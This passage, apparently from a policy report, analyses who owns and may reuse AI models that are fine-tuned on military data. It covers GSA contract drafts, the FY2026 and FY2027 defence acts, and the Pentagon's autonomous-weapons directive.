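| Changed weights | The government owns them | The company probably owns them, and the Army has a licence | Nothing without written permission under the GSA drafts; otherwise it depends on the contract and on secrecy rules |
| Images and test set | The government owns them | The government owns them | Nothing outside the contract |
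| Logs of prompts and answers | The government owns them | It depends on the contract | Under the March GSA draft, only technical records such as processing times |

A party can own a model without holding it. Under the June GSA draft, the company does not have to disclose model weights, so the Army might own a tuned model that runs on the company's servers without ever having had a copy of it. Under the Pentagon's plan for training on classified data, the company might own weights that secrecy rules forbid it to take away.

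Both GSA drafts require the company, when the contract ends, to delete government data from its systems and certify in writing that it has done so. The March draft explicitly includes tuned models. The government's licence to use the base model ends at about the same time. If the company tuned the model with an adapter, the Army could keep the adapter but could not run it without the base model. An agency that wants to keep using the tuned model should therefore negotiate a continuing licence to the base model before tuning starts.

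The hardest question is what the company may do with what its engineers have learned. Suppose they discover that enlarging the area around the wheels makes the model much better at spotting decoys. They could try the same method on commercial pictures of lorries and use it in the next public model, which would contain nothing from the Army's images. The March GSA draft lets a company keep work it develops independently, "without use of or reference to the Government's confidential information". The engineers referred to that information when they made the discovery, so the exception probably does not protect the new work. The Army would still find it very hard to prove where the idea came from.

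Under an other transaction agreement, the two sides can negotiate every row of the table from scratch. The Army could accept a narrow licence for a lower price, or insist on owning the tuned weights. An agreement without terms on the weights would be the worst outcome for both, because neither could safely rely on the ordinary rules.

### What Congress has enacted

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) find that many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards for itself. None of the provisions they analyse specifies who owns a tuned model.

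Section 1513, on security, comes closest to covering training data. It requires a framework against risks such as poisoned data, tampering and insiders who misuse their access. The Pentagon must then change its acquisition rules, or take a similar step, to apply the resulting practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. For the launcher model, these practices could cover who may add images to the training set and how the company protects the weights from theft.

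Congress told the Pentagon to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that officials will give security enough weight, because Hegseth declared in his January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon had to report its progress to Congress by 16 June 2026.

Section 1533 created a team that has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles, but Congress set no minimum score for models. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so some of the models in use today will probably be retired before the Pentagon has to assess them.

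The definition of a major system also leaves a gap, because it covers only systems that at least 500 people in the Pentagon use each year. That includes GenAI.mil, which has more than a million users, but excludes a launcher model that 60 image analysts use to prepare target files, even though its mistakes could be much more serious than an error on a travel form. The Pentagon could apply the framework to smaller systems too, but Congress did not clearly require it to.

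Section 1535 requires senior officials to form a committee on advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities across most tasks, and by 31 January 2027 to send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing them. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material indicating whether it had met.

As well as asking for reports, the same act bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek, from government use. Congress has been willing to restrict what the Pentagon buys from Chinese suppliers, but has mostly left American suppliers' terms to the Pentagon.

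### Directive 3000.09 and the June memorandum

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. The directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that this standard requires people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. It does not require an officer to approve each shot.

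The directive controls such weapons mainly through senior review. Three top officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three have to approve it again before forces use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Congress has not limited these waivers, but since the 2026 act the Pentagon has had to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. It must be unclassified, although secret details can go in an annex. Earlier acts already required annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon could extend a waiver beyond its expected end without sending a new notice,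 and suggest that Congress close that gap.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, ordering Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the reviews should take account of AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The old directive stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it, even if the deadline passes.

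Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could both find support in that wording. Respect for the chain of command might strengthen human responsibility by requiring an identifiable officer to answer for every weapon. It might also mean that software should carry out a commander's lawful order whatever its developer thinks, which is the point the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over. Regular reviews make sense when the technology changes this quickly, but they also give each administration an opportunity to relax the rules.

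The Pentagon and OpenAI might also disagree about which version applied if the new one required less testing than the 2023 version cited in OpenAI's contract.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. More suppliers would then handle military data, and more contracts would have to settle who owns the results. Basumallik and colleagues note that it was unclear how this revision would fit with the procurement guidelines that Congress had ordered on a longer timetable.

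### The 2027 defence act

The 2027 act, which Congress was still working on in December 2026, could go further on autonomous weapons. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposing it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before for the same reason. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions, but that text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

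The House committee's text on autonomous weapons gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop the use of force. The Senate committee's text set out a much more detailed policy, with minimum standards that the Pentagon could not simply rewrite. It included a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But it did not directly address the waiver for urgent military needs, so it was unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip the review.

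A law would give the limits a firmer basis than a directive or a developer's contract. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to use the annual defence act for that purpose. The usual objection is that a detailed law may become outdated. Using the annual act partly answers this, because Congress can correct mistakes in the next year's bill. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed rule could also expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it.

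The House Armed Services Committee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the Senate bill would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, instead of requiring the government to show that a restriction is wrong.

That change mainly helps forces that need to repair their own equipment. It might also help the Army obtain records of how a company tuned the launcher model. It is less certain that the change would cover the model's weights, because lawyers could argue over whether weights count as technical data, software or neither.

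The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) sets out the negotiated bill, which includes a pilot programme for automated data security in AI systems. Automated data security tools search an organisation's storage for sensitive files and check who can open them. They could find a copy of the HERON report in the wrong folder before somebody trained a model on it. The bill also includes a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem". Better-connected data makes training easier, so the more successful the demonstration is, the sooner the Pentagon will have to decide what companies may learn from the data.

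A separate proposal, Senate bill S. 4656, includes training and fine-tuning in its definitions. Most of the other measures concern how the military buys, tests or uses a finished model, so these definitions would make it harder to argue that a rule on AI did not cover fine-tuning. But definitions alone do not prohibit anything, and to settle the launcher example, a law would also have to specify who owns the changed weights and limit what the company could do with them.

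### What remains unsettled about training data

These drafts, acts and bills deal mostly with data that the government gives to a company, but much military data has a more complicated origin. Anduril's library of drone threats, for instance, belongs to Anduril, but some of its recordings may come from equipment that the company operates for the armed forces. The March GSA draft covers data "created for" the government and submitted to an AI system. If Anduril recorded a drone under an Army contract and then used the recording to tune OpenAI's model under a private agreement, there could be a dispute over whether the recording fits that description.

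Data from allies raises a similar difficulty. Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 launcher images came from Britain, on condition that only the US Army would use them. Under the GSA drafts, the images would count as US government data once an official submitted them. Britain's condition would still apply between the two governments, but the company might not know about it. If Britain later withdrew its permission, somebody would have to decide whether deleting the images was enough or whether the Army also had to retrain the model.

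The people who appear in the data have even less protection against its use for training. An agency may lawfully collect intercepted calls to look for a particular arms dealer, and later want to train a model on all of them. The GSA drafts would stop a company from using those calls for its own products, and the March version includes a provision for tools to detect and reject personal information. Neither draft determines whether the agency itself may train a model on the calls. Privacy and surveillance law may restrict this, but lawmakers wrote most of that law for searches and files, before anyone could encode the contents of a million calls in a model's weights.

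Deletion is also poorly defined and hard to verify. A company can delete the images and the tuned model and certify that it has done so, but the government has no simple way to confirm that no copy or derived model survives. For example, the company might have trained a smaller model on the tuned model's answers. Those answers are government data under the GSA drafts, so training on them would break the clause, but an inspector who looked only at the smaller model might never notice. These measures also don't set an acceptable risk that a tuned model will reveal parts of its training data, or explain how secret the weights become.

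### The case for leaving it to contracts

There is a good argument for settling these questions contract by contract, because a model that fills in travel forms and one that recognises decoys need different rules. Suppose a company would charge $10 million to tune the launcher model if it could never reuse the result, but $6 million if it could sell the model to allied armies. The Pentagon might take the discount for images of old, well-known launchers and pay the full price where a label reveals something HERON detected. A general ban on reuse would remove that choice.

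Contracts can also adapt faster than statutes. A law passed in 2020 might have regulated data labelling and image classifiers, and would have fitted today's language models badly. GSA had to rewrite its own clause within a few months, which is a reason not to settle everything in advance. A rigid rule might also discourage the companies with the best models from bidding, particularly if they feared losing control of improvements they could have made without the government's data. For classified work, a public rule cannot describe the particular secrets it has to protect.

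These are strong reasons for flexible rules, but they depend on both sides knowing what they are agreeing to and protecting everyone affected. The Pentagon has the money, while the company knows much more about what its model could learn from the data. Neither has much reason to represent people whose phone calls end up in the training data. When a contract is kept secret, other companies cannot learn from it and Congress cannot easily correct its bad terms.

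Congress could let the parties set the terms but require every military contract that involves tuning a model to state who owns and who holds the changed weights, what the company may reuse, and what happens to both when the contract ends. If the contract left any of this out, the law could forbid reuse until the government agreed to it in writing. The Pentagon could send the terms to the defence committees, with a classified annex where necessary, as it already does for waivers on autonomous weapons.
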